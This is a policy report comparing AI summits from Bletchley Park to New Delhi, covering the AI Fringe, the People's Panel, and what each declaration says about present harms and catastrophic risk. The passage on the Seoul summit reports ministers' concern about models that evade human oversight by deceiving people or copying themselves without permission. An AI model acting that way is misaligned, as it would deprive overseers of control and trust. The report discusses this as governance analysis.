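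It is harder to tell what went unsaid because of the mix of participants. The corporate partners evidently did not stop civil society groups from criticising voluntary promises in print. But the paper doesn't attribute views to individual organisations, and its industry chapter does not list its contributors. Readers therefore can't tell what Workday, which sells software for managing staff, thinks of a law on AI at work, or whether Google DeepMind agreed with the chapter's content on existential risk. Sponsors also had little need to censor the discussion, because the format did not require anyone to answer for a particular product.

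### Where academia, civil society and industry parted

Responsible AI UK, a research programme, prepared the paper's academic chapter with the Alan Turing Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the civil society chapter, and Faculty, an AI company, edited the one on industry. Each chapter summarises the consensus within one sector, so the paper shows how the sectors differ but little of the disagreement within them.

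All three sectors wanted clearer rules, more training in AI and a larger role for the public. They differed on how much new law this would take, and on whether catastrophic risks needed discussing at all.

| | Academia | Civil society | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Laws for particular uses, such as policing | Comprehensive new legislation, and a separate bill on AI at work | Stronger powers and resources for existing regulators, by sector |
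| Voluntary promises | Not discussed | Not effective, now or in the longer term | Regulators should lead, so that firms do not have to guess |
| Existential risk | Not discussed | Not discussed by name | Important, but present-day effects should have priority |
| The public | Research into what communities want | A part in policy and in the UK AI Safety Institute | Wider involvement, and better AI literacy |

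Industry contributors supported regulation more than one might expect. They wanted regulators to have the money and authority to enforce rules, and they backed a practical right to redress for people affected by AI decisions. Such a right could have helped the Dutch parents in the childcare benefits scandal. But the contributors also thought that informed users would make government "less reliant" on uniform regulation, and they suggested treating explainability (how well people can understand an AI system's output) as a matter of user experience. A clear interface may help someone who chooses to use a chatbot, but it does much less for a benefit claimant who didn't choose the software and can't switch.

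Civil society groups wanted Parliament to give regulators access to information about AI systems and to put legal duties on those who develop, deploy and use them. They also wanted immediate consultation on a bill on algorithms at work. Academics made more selective proposals. Marion Oswald, a law professor, recommended laws that define which uses of AI the justice system may allow, and a dedicated body to oversee the AI that police forces buy and use.

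The industry contributors made a version of the distraction argument about existential risk. The critics of Bletchley Park had used that argument to seek protection from harmful systems, while the industry chapter recommends dealing with public worries so that more people will adopt AI. However, the chapter also asks government to make "provisions to address existential risks".

One of the industry contributors' reasons, that existential risks fall outside the general public's sphere of influence, is weak. The claim is true, but it is a reason for governments to deal with such risks, since nobody else can do it for the public. It is also true of many present harms, such as those from landlords' screening software, which tenants can do little about.

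Civil society's silence on the subject is more surprising. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had signed the same communiqué that week. The six organisations behind the civil society chapter did not include the Centre or any other group that works mainly on extreme risks. They criticised the AI Safety Institute's focus on frontier AI as too narrow and wanted the institute to study AI in hospitals, government and social media. That is a reasonable request, but the chapter leaves out the case for regulation that supporters of both agendas had just made together.

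### The People's Panel

Connected by Data came up with the Panel and circulated a proposal for it about a month before the summit. The proposal drew on citizens' juries and on the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a group of voters studies a ballot measure and reports to the rest of the electorate. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* argues that if AI will affect everyone, industry, government and elite institutions should not shape the debate alone. The Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two Cambridge-based programmes supported the project, and the firm Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions.

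The organisers chose twelve people by lottery, and eleven finished after one fell ill. They spent more than 30 hours together. They first met in a two-hour video call the week before, then spent four days in London, where they attended selected Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried generative AI tools and talked one to one with scientists. They also followed news from Bletchley Park. On the Friday they presented seven recommendations:

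1. A global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south included.
2. A British system of governance that puts citizens at the heart of decisions, with evidence from roundtables of experts, civil society and industry.
3. A campaign to raise awareness of AI across society, covering risks such as social media addiction as well as opportunities.
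4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, perhaps with a training fund that employers pay into.
5. A continuing national conversation, for which the Panel itself should stay in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when things go wrong.

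Most of these recommendations are about who should decide and who should be able to check. None mentions biological weapons, loss of control or discrimination. The first recommendation, a global body, would suit either agenda, because the body could set limits on frontier models or standards for welfare software. The flight recorder suits present harms better, because its record would help someone contest a wrongful decision but might come too late to be of much use after a catastrophe.

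The Panel's discussions leaned more clearly towards present harms. Members drew up red lines for AI, including wider inequality, profiling that creates discrimination, abuse of personal data, and the replacement of human contact where it is best. They thought social media companies often came close to crossing them already. They also asked why Britain was not writing stronger laws, as the European Union was. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one member asked.

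This does not show what the British public thinks about catastrophic risk. The members heard what was said at the Fringe and learned about the summit second-hand. A similar group that had spent four days with biosecurity experts might have written a different list. The Panel was also very small, with only eleven members. The *Perspectives* paper calls the Panel representative but acknowledges that no one group can speak for the entire public and that members disagreed on some points.

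One facilitator noticed that a number of members left less fearful of AI, more positive about it, and more confident that they could challenge it. This may be because they had learned more, or because they had just spent a week at an event where about half the partners were businesses. There was no comparison group to separate the two effects.

#### The independent evaluation

An independent evaluation examined how the Panel had worked and what people thought of it. Connected by Data had asked readers of its last daily bulletin for feedback in an anonymous survey. The evaluation's survey of stakeholders was small, and the evaluation concluded that it was too early to judge the Panel's lasting influence. People who follow a daily bulletin about a citizens' panel probably like citizens' panels, so even positive feedback from them would be weak evidence that the Panel influenced ministers.

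Connected by Data itself concluded that the Panel had demonstrated the "feasibility, utility and value" of such a review. The week does demonstrate feasibility, since people who knew little about AI at the start produced usable recommendations within days, and the organisers had set up the Panel in about a month. Value is harder to establish, because it depends on whether anyone with power used the recommendations.

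### Effects on policy

The organisers' main evidence that the Fringe affected government is in the foreword to *Perspectives*, where they wrote that they were encouraged that the government's response to its AI white paper consultation reflected "some of the issues raised at the AI Fringe", such as bias, privacy and skills. They did not claim to have caused this, and it would be hard to show that they had, because the white paper had already made fairness a principle in March 2023, seven months before the Fringe, and many other groups had raised the same issues.

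The Panel's influence is easier to follow outside government. A climate charity mentioned it within a fortnight, which Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) reported as an early "ripple". In December 2023 members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit, and three of them later joined a session with staff from eleven businesses in finance, healthcare and utilities. Connected by Data's *Connected conversation people's panel* (2024) reports that speakers at a discussion in March 2024 thought the Panel was still having a "ripple effect" on talk about policy. These speakers were not neutral, since they were Panel members, the facilitators' director and people from the Panel's advisory group, including a director of Milltown Partners.

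The most substantial follow-up was in research. The Panel advised Public Voices in AI, a project that reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes and surveyed over 3,500 people, as UKAIRS describes. The project's researchers took the members' advice on presentation and published findings as an online comic, according to the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*. Researchers and a campaign group therefore partly fulfilled the fifth recommendation, to keep the Panel going. But the Panel had wanted a place in government decisions, and none of these appearances gave it one.

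### The Fringe and other parallel events after 2023

The Fringe shrank after its first year. It returned on 5 June 2024 to complement the Seoul summit with a half-day event of two main panels, one on AI safety and the other on responsible and trustworthy AI, according to Smith's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024). In February 2025 it grew again, with 25 partners and events in Paris and London, and was an officially accredited side event of the French summit. Davies's *Public Voice in AI Development and Governance @ The Fringe Paris Hub* (2025) advertises an invitation-only hour on how to include the public in AI governance. The next day the Fringe was back at the British Library to discuss the Paris outcomes, as RAi UK's *AI Fringe 2025* (2025) announced.

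After the 2026 New Delhi summit, the Fringe and techUK held a panel discussion and drinks reception in London, where people who had been to India reported back. The invitation, Milltown Partners' *AI Fringe x techUK*, is addressed to "fellow leaders" in AI policy. The event could help British organisations stay informed, but it came too late to present anything to the governments in New Delhi.

Other groups had meanwhile started parallel events. The first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, did the most to join the two agendas. OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists three Nobel laureates among the speakers: Maria Ressa, a journalist known for her work on disinformation, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophe. According to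 the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), the conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. This was a single list for all three groups, unlike the Fringe's paper, which had put each sector's views in a separate chapter.

The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) met in Paris on 8 February, after an online session in January. PAIRS (2025) was an unofficial event about public control over AI, including "creative resistance to AI-related harms". Connected by Data helped to organise it, so it is in part a successor to the People's Panel. Sieber, a McGill University researcher and one of the organisers, said in McGill's *Having Tough Conversations About AI Ethics* that the event was over capacity. The organisers later wrote in Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* that side events, in Britain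 as in France, were "where the real discussions happened". The organisers have an obvious interest in thinking so, but *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) also found that side events had become more formal homes for the ethics and safety communities as official agendas narrowed. The danger is that a host can then answer complaints about the main summit by pointing to the side events.

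By the New Delhi summit, each of the two communities had its own event, and both were held on 18 February 2026. PAIRS ran from nine to five at the India International Centre, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Global Partnership network 2026 India AI Impact Summit* (2026). At the Imperial Hotel, the safety association co-hosted an invitation-only day with AI Safety Connect (2026), a group that wants closer international cooperation on AI safety. About 250 people came, including the Dutch prime minister and staff of frontier companies. Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks* reported that Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of the group, said "safety" kept disappearing from the summits' titles and that he feared it was disappearing from their agendas too. The event also covered topics other than catastrophic risk,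 with demonstrations of child safety tests and a speech on whether women and farmers would benefit from AI.

The two agendas shared a topic that day. AI Safety Connect held a workshop on which AI risks governments should treat as unacceptable, building on an international call for "red lines". The Ada Lovelace Institute also had a session on enforcing red lines, at the summit's main venue across town.

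## What did the Paris summit broaden, and what did it drop?

The AI Action Summit in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025, gave more attention to work, the environment and access to AI than the Bletchley Park summit had. Far more people took part, and a union leader spoke in the main hall. But the final text contains no specific promise on catastrophic risks, nor the words "bias", "discrimination" and "privacy". Political leaders talked mostly about investment, and several argued for lighter regulation.

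### What Seoul had already added

The agenda had begun to broaden at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed there that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "inter-related goals" (UK government, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

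The ministers were more specific about catastrophic risks than governments had been at Bletchley Park. They said that severe risks could come from models that gave meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, or from models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. The leaders also backed cooperation between national AI safety institutes and noted the frontier companies' new commitments.

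Seoul made less progress on present harms. Ministers wanted to guard against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, including those of systems already in use, and they encouraged everyone involved to "remedy adverse impacts". But neither Seoul text mentions bias, although the Bletchley Declaration did. Governments mostly used "inclusivity" to mean a fair share of AI's benefits, through digital skills, help for developing countries and respect for different languages. The ministers also praised "automated procedures" in public services, including welfare, without warning in that passage about wrongful decisions.

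Inclusion in this sense is a good cause, but it differs from preventing present harms. A farmer who can't get crop advice in her own language needs more access to AI, whereas the Dutch parents in the childcare benefits scandal needed protection from it. The Paris summit also blurred these two aims.

### How France and India set up the summit

France divided the preparations into five tracks, each under its own envoy. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* sets out what they were for:

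- **Public interest AI:** shared datasets, open models and other tools that any country or organisation could reuse.
- **Future of work:** better measurement of AI's effects on jobs and of management by algorithm, and tools that avoid sex discrimination in hiring.
- **Innovation and culture:** faster adoption of AI, with copyright and pay for creative work.
- **Trust in AI:** cybersecurity, malicious use, disinformation and common safety standards, with ethics and discrimination "also" up for discussion.
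- **Global governance:** coordination of existing initiatives, and a way in for countries outside them.

On paper, the summit's tracks covered much of both the present-harms and catastrophic-risk agendas. Discrimination appeared in two and the serious risks of malicious use in one. Loss of control appeared in none of them. Before the summit, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the event, said there was no evidence of that risk yet. Tech Policy Press also noted beforehand that trust, the theme that continued the Bletchley Park and Seoul discussions, was "no longer the central pillar".

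India co-chaired the summit, had members on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and led the governance group jointly with France. The steering committee met five times and included representatives from some 40 countries and international institutions, as well as from universities, companies and civil society. More than 700 people joined the working groups from the summer of 2024. The organisers also held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended, and a public consultation that drew several thousand contributions. The trust group included some 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies.

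Britain had consulted far less widely before Bletchley Park. It is less clear that the Paris consultation shaped the outcome, and the governance group's work gives reason for doubt. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. They met for seven months to map the areas that AI governance has to cover. A 7 February draft of the summit's final text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a sentence on this mapping. In the final version, governments only "take notes of" discussions in other forums.

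### What governments agreed

The final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, work, sustainability and international cooperation. Like the earlier declarations, it covers only civil uses. It addresses the economy more broadly than the Bletchley Declaration does, but harm in much less detail.

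| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Support for bridging the digital divide and for developing countries' capacity | First priority, with a new public interest AI platform |
| Work | Employment as one field where AI already poses risks | AI that "positively shapes" labour markets; observatories to study jobs, skills and working conditions |
| Environment | AI as a help with clean energy, biodiversity and climate | AI's own energy use; an observatory with the International Energy Agency |
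| Market concentration | Nothing | Something to avoid |
| Rights and fairness | Human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection |
| Catastrophic risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; concern about biotechnology, cybersecurity and control | Nothing specific |
| Work on safety | Shared evidence on frontier risks; national policies on testing | Praise for the earlier summits; more work on information integrity and transparency |

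The passage on work is new. Governments want the observatories to look at working conditions and "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between employers, unions and governments. Neither phrase is in the Bletchley Declaration. But governments promised only to study AI at work and set no rules for it. Market concentration, which worries people on both sides, is mentioned in half a clause of a priority about making innovation thrive, and governments set no task to address it.

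The paragraph on safety is three sentences long. In it, governments commend the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation), the only specific risk they name. They do not mention the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose before Paris, or the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition had come out less than two weeks before the summit. The paragraph is identical in the draft of 7 February, so criticism after the text leaked that week did not change it.

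The Statement therefore does less well on the first of the four tests than the Bletchley Declaration, although it covers more subjects. The Declaration is the better source for a government's acknowledgement that AI systems discriminate, or that they might help somebody make a biological weapon.

#### The launches

Paris produced more new institutions than the earlier summits, but almost all of them served the broader agenda. The largest was Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI. The Statement lists nine founding governments: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Google and Salesforce were among the "core partners", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. Current AI aimed to widen access to good datasets, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects.

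France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union led a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. Climate Action reported that Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, announced that the agency's observatory would open on 10 April and collect data on AI's electricity needs. The French presidency also released the *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work*.

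#### How many signed

News reports put the number of signatories at about 60 to 64. The French presidency's list of 11 February has 73 numbered entries, but it includes Estonia twice and 15 entries that are not states. The best figure for the day itself is therefore 57 states, including the Vatican. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada adds Cambodia, which makes 58, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted 61 countries and the same two bodies, so a few more countries probably joined afterwards.

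Only governments and blocs sign these texts, except on the first French list, which also includes the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a rights group that had been a guest at Bletchley Park. The Canadian copy omits these organisations. China is on both lists, while the United Kingdom and the United States are on neither.

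### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

News reports tended to put the two refusals together, but the two governments had different objections.

#### Britain

The prime minister's office said the Statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with harder questions about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quoted a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US". Vallance (2025), a science minister, gave the same two reasons a fortnight later in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. Twycross (2025), another minister, gave them again that July in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

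The wording that would have satisfied Britain is less clear. A British government source told Reuters that the UK had concerns about specific language and could not get it amended, according to PYMNTS. In April the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer asked Patrick Vallance which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with the details (Hansard's *AI* (2025)). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

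Some observers suspected a simpler motive. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, wondered whether ministers were "trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The government had an obvious reason to want that, but it also signed a separate agreement on sustainability in Paris, which would be odd if its only aim was to please Washington. Its stated complaint about security was also close to what safety researchers were saying about the same paragraph.

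The British position did little to address present harms. Days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly reported that the institute would no longer consider bias or freedom of expression. Fifteen months earlier, Matt Clifford had told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk.

#### The United States

The American government did not give a formal reason. CSIS reported that the government disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best public evidence of its reasons is Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the other leaders on 11 February.

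"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", Vance said, according to Reuters. He had come to talk about AI opportunity. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and said that EU rules on privacy and online content imposed heavy costs on small firms. He also told governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would tie them to a master. He did not name China but appeared to mean it.

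Vance used some of the vocabulary of present harms. He wanted AI to be free from "ideological bias", by which he meant political slant and censorship. Researchers on discrimination usually use "bias" for problems such as a hiring system that marks women down. He also promised to protect American workers. Tennison found the speech "confused" on this point, because Vance championed worker voice and competition while attacking the regulation they depend on.

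The United States refused to sign the final Statement, and it is unclear how much it had shaped the text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in a commentary for RUSI that *The Times* had reported three American conditions: no reference to existential risk, to AI's environmental impact or to the United Nations. If that is right, the Americans got only the first, since the Statement covers both AI's energy use and the UN. They may not have had to press for it, given the French organisers' views on existential risk.

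The hosts could have done little to satisfy both countries that refused to sign. Stronger language on security might have persuaded Britain, but it would not have addressed the American objections to inclusion and multilateral cooperation.

### The complaint that risk had disappeared

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations on new security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. He also wrote that the opening speaker told delegates existential risk was science fiction.

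Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They also complained that the programme had no slot for companies to report on the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called the leaked draft's silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" (Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*). The Future of Life Institute asked countries not to sign.

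Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on the company's website. He thanked the French government, then named three subjects that had needed more attention. He said that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Governments had to deal with security risks, from weapons to AI systems that act on their own, and should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help measure the dangers. They also had to prepare for what might be the largest change to the global labour market in history.

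Amodei is in an awkward position as a critic because his company, Anthropic, builds the systems he warns about and would benefit from a policy of keeping democracies ahead. His request for enforcement is more persuasive because it would also bind Anthropic. The summit did take up his third subject in a track on work, but he was thinking of far greater disruption than the observatories were designed to study.

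"Excised" is fair for loss of control but a little strong for the other risks. The press kit included plans for work on cybersecurity and malicious use. On 11 February, between 250 and 300 AI developers and security experts were due to spend half a day rehearsing cyberattacks that involved AI. Britain signed an agreement on cybersecurity at the summit. The safety researchers lost the leaders' attention and a serious treatment of the worst outcomes in the summit's text.

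### The complaint that inclusion was empty

The official agenda had moved towards the subjects of campaigners on present harms, so they might have expected to be happier, though some were pleased to be there. Christy Hoffman, the general secretary of the international union federation UNI Global Union, was due to speak in the Grand Palais on the first day. In her prepared remarks she warned that AI was likely to displace "many millions" of workers within five years, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). No union had been on the Bletchley Park guest list. Paris did much better for present harms on the second of the four tests, which concerns seats and time.

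The text still disappointed them. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies of Euronews, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing without a shared understanding. On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories "just committed to talking more". David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute wanted "action" to include putting right the harms that researchers had already found. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the Statement offered no tools to hold technology companies accountable.

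Galissaire's objection is the most useful because it explains how so many governments could agree. China, France and Nigeria can all sign a statement supporting inclusive AI if each decides what that means. A right to an explanation for rejected job applicants would have helped those applicants more, but it would have been harder for governments to sign.

Kak and Myers West, the directors of the AI Now Institute, attended as delegates and were more worried about what was happening outside the drafting. They supported the French plan for public interest AI but thought a global "arms race" was about to eclipse it. They wrote that most of the solutions for workers were about retraining, and they wanted workers and their representatives to have a decisive say in whether an employer uses AI systems at all. They also objected to the prominence of military AI around the summit.

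The launches got mixed reviews. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp called Current AI an encouraging use of money, but dismissed the coalition for sustainable AI as "window-dressing" because its founding document was explicitly non-binding. Abeba Birhane, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Lab, doubted the idea of public interest AI. She argued, in remarks quoted by Computer Weekly, that most such projects amount to "giving the 'public' more AI". A better public dataset may make a risk score less likely to flag someone wrongly as a fraudster, but it does not give people who have already been flagged a way to appeal.

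Not everyone in this group regretted the treatment of catastrophic risk. The Georgetown academic Mark MacCarthy welcomed the chance to marginalise existential risk, which he thinks has distracted governments from real dangers (*AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, 2025). But his list of real dangers includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, and so covers much of what the AI safety institutes were testing for. He also thought it would be unfortunate if governments downgraded bias along with existential risk.

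### The organisers' case

The French organisers had a serious argument for the change, which was that many countries had been missing from earlier discussions. According to their press kit, seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. For a government in the second group, a summit on the frontier models of a few American and Chinese companies was about other countries' products. Getting access to AI at all was a more pressing problem, which the Bletchley Park summit had barely covered.

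Bouverot also denied that she was ignoring risk. She told French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" and to help AI develop well. *‘Engine of inequality’* (Milmo, 2025) reports that she described AI's environmental trajectory as unsustainable in her opening speech. Macron told the closing session that he wanted to cut red tape, but that people would reject AI without enough regulation to make it trustworthy. His co-host, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, called for collective efforts to set standards and address risks.

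Some of the summit's defenders thought its critics were judging it by the wrong document. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the events that matter "result in institutions, money, change and delivery", and that Paris had produced Current AI. Rebecca Finlay, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park, told Axios that the right conversations were happening because the right people were there, even if the official actions brought no tangible progress. Her organisation, the Partnership on AI, is listed as a signatory. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, who criticised the talk of deregulation, still credited France with "broadening the tent".

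Bracken is right that a funded institution can do more than a paragraph. That supports the public interest track, but it doesn't explain why governments dropped the thresholds from Seoul, which ministers from France and India had agreed to work on. A summit with five tracks and 700 advisers had room for an update on them. The organisers' view that loss of control lacked evidence doesn't explain the omission either, because the thresholds also covered chemical and biological weapons, a danger that would fall under the press kit's language on malicious use.

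### Did competition push out both agendas?

Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California who studies AI's social and environmental costs, wrote that the summit "ends in rupture". The American Bazaar quotes her contrasting "AI accelerationists", who wanted more capital, more energy and "no guardrails", with a "public interest camp" that supports labour, sustainability, shared data, safety and oversight. In this account, people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about catastrophe are now on the same side, and the main division is between them and the accelerationists, who are winning.

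There is good evidence that safety lost ground at the Paris summit. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion programme, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion. "We have to cut red tape – and we will", she said. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told delegates that the biggest risk could be missing out. On the second day, thousands of entrepreneurs attended a business day across town. CSIS found that companies that had written safety frameworks after the Seoul summit used the stage in Paris to show new products instead.

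OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built in their countries than in safety. The company had a commercial interest in saying so. But Kak and Myers West, critics of the company with the opposite interest, also described closed-door conversations in which governments courted industry. Because the two accounts agree despite these opposing interests, they are probably right about what ministers wanted.

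National rivalry made this worse. A few weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap reasoning model, and shares in the American chip maker Nvidia had fallen 17%. Donald Trump had just scrapped his predecessor's AI safety measures. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many of his colleagues had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

These events explain only part of the summit's design, though. The five working groups had started meeting in the summer of 2024, before Trump's election and well before DeepSeek's model. France had also planned from the start to promote its own industry, so it had invited some of the competition itself. In the press kit, a chapter on France as "a global leader in artificial intelligence", with figures for its start-ups and its nuclear electricity, comes before the aims of the summit.

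Competition reduced political attention to both present harms and catastrophic risks, and with it some of the willingness to regulate. Neither lost funding to data centres, because the billions for those were mostly private money that nobody would otherwise have spent on testing welfare software or securing frontier models. The loss of attention was larger for catastrophic risks, which had dominated the first summit. Present harms had received less attention at the summits to begin with, and they gained a track on work and a union speaker.

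The greater loss for present harms may have been in law. Around the time of the summit, the European Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive, which was meant to help people seek redress when an AI system had infringed their rights. Sandra Wachter, a law and technology professor at Oxford, told Computer Weekly that she worried about people "not being able to get their day in court". The two-day summit can't have caused the decision, because the Commission would have needed longer to reach it, but the decision fits what von der Leyen said in Paris about red tape.

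Crawford's single camp was more a hope than a reality. The Ada Lovelace Institute came close to it, since Marcus criticised the Statement both for lacking accountability and for failing to build on earlier safety commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh also noticed that discussion of current harms had been "notably muted", but he concluded that the two agendas should be kept apart. He argued that trying to cover extreme risk, AI acceleration and societal harms at the next summit would confuse separate issues, increase tension between the communities and weaken the results. He also thought the United States would accept a narrow process on the most advanced models more readily than rules for the whole of society. Campos and Touzet suggested two tracks within the summits, one on frontier AI and one on AI in the public interest.

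The argument about the United States is strong, given what Vance said. The argument about dilution is weaker, because Paris is a poor test of it. The Statement has no sentence on either biological weapons or biased hiring, so one did not replace the other. In Seoul nine months earlier, governments had put innovation and inclusion beside safety and still agreed on a detailed passage about weapons, deception and thresholds, which the host and the American government both wanted.

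## Did the New Delhi summit bring the two agendas closer?

The AI Impact Summit of 16 to 20 February 2026 did little to bring the two agendas closer. It was mostly about a third subject, how poorer countries can get a fair share of AI's benefits. The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign in Paris, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It contains no promise on catastrophic risks and does not include the words "bias", "discrimination" or "human rights". The companies' new commitments may help people whose languages AI handles badly, but they do not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

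### How India set up the summit

India gave the summit three themes, "People, Planet, and Progress", and seven working groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, the groups covered economic growth and social good, access to AI resources, science, human capital, inclusion, resilience and efficiency, and "safe and trusted AI". India chaired all seven, with co-chairs from other countries. The organisers consulted more than 500 organisations and held sessions in cities such as Cape Town, Oslo and Tokyo.

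The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, and Alanoca and Okolo note that for the first time people could attend without an invitation. This number is hard to compare with the hundred or so delegates at Bletchley Park because the New Delhi event was, as Gupta (2026) described it in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, closer to a festival or a trade exhibition. The declaration was still left to governments and a few international bodies.

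### What the declaration contains

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration has a short passage for each of the seven groups. In each passage, governments praise a goal and then "take note of" or "recognize" a project that countries can choose to join.

| Theme | What governments noted | Bearing on the two agendas |
|---|---|---|
| AI resources | A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI | Could loosen a few companies' hold on AI |
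| Growth and social good | A collection of AI uses for others to copy | None directly |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Could serve both, depending on the tools |
| Science | A network of research institutions | None directly |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging good practice | Access to services, but not wrongful denial of them |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining, and a guide to workforce development | Job loss, but not working conditions |
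| Resilience and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI, and a guide to infrastructure | AI's energy use |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, but "risk", "harm" and "safety" never appear. Governments come closest to discussing safety in the passage on secure and trusted AI, where they say it is important to better understand "potential security aspects". They also recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". A ministry could read this passage as support for testing frontier models or for leaving them alone. The second International AI Safety Report had come out just over two weeks earlier, but governments did not mention it in the declaration.

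Only the passage on skills in the New Delhi text is about workers. Retraining may help a clerk whose job disappears, but it does nothing for a warehouse worker when software sets an impossible pace. The Paris Statement included observatories to study working conditions. On the first of this report's four tests, which compares the texts, New Delhi therefore does worse than Paris on present harms and no better on catastrophic risks.

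#### Who endorsed it

The copy of the New Delhi Declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 89 endorsers, made up of 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, so a few governments or organisations probably joined late. The 87 countries include China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, but not Nigeria or South Africa. Only about 58 states signed on the day at the Paris summit.

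### Why the United States and Britain could endorse it

India got both signatures with a text that leaves out most of what the American government had reportedly disliked in Paris.

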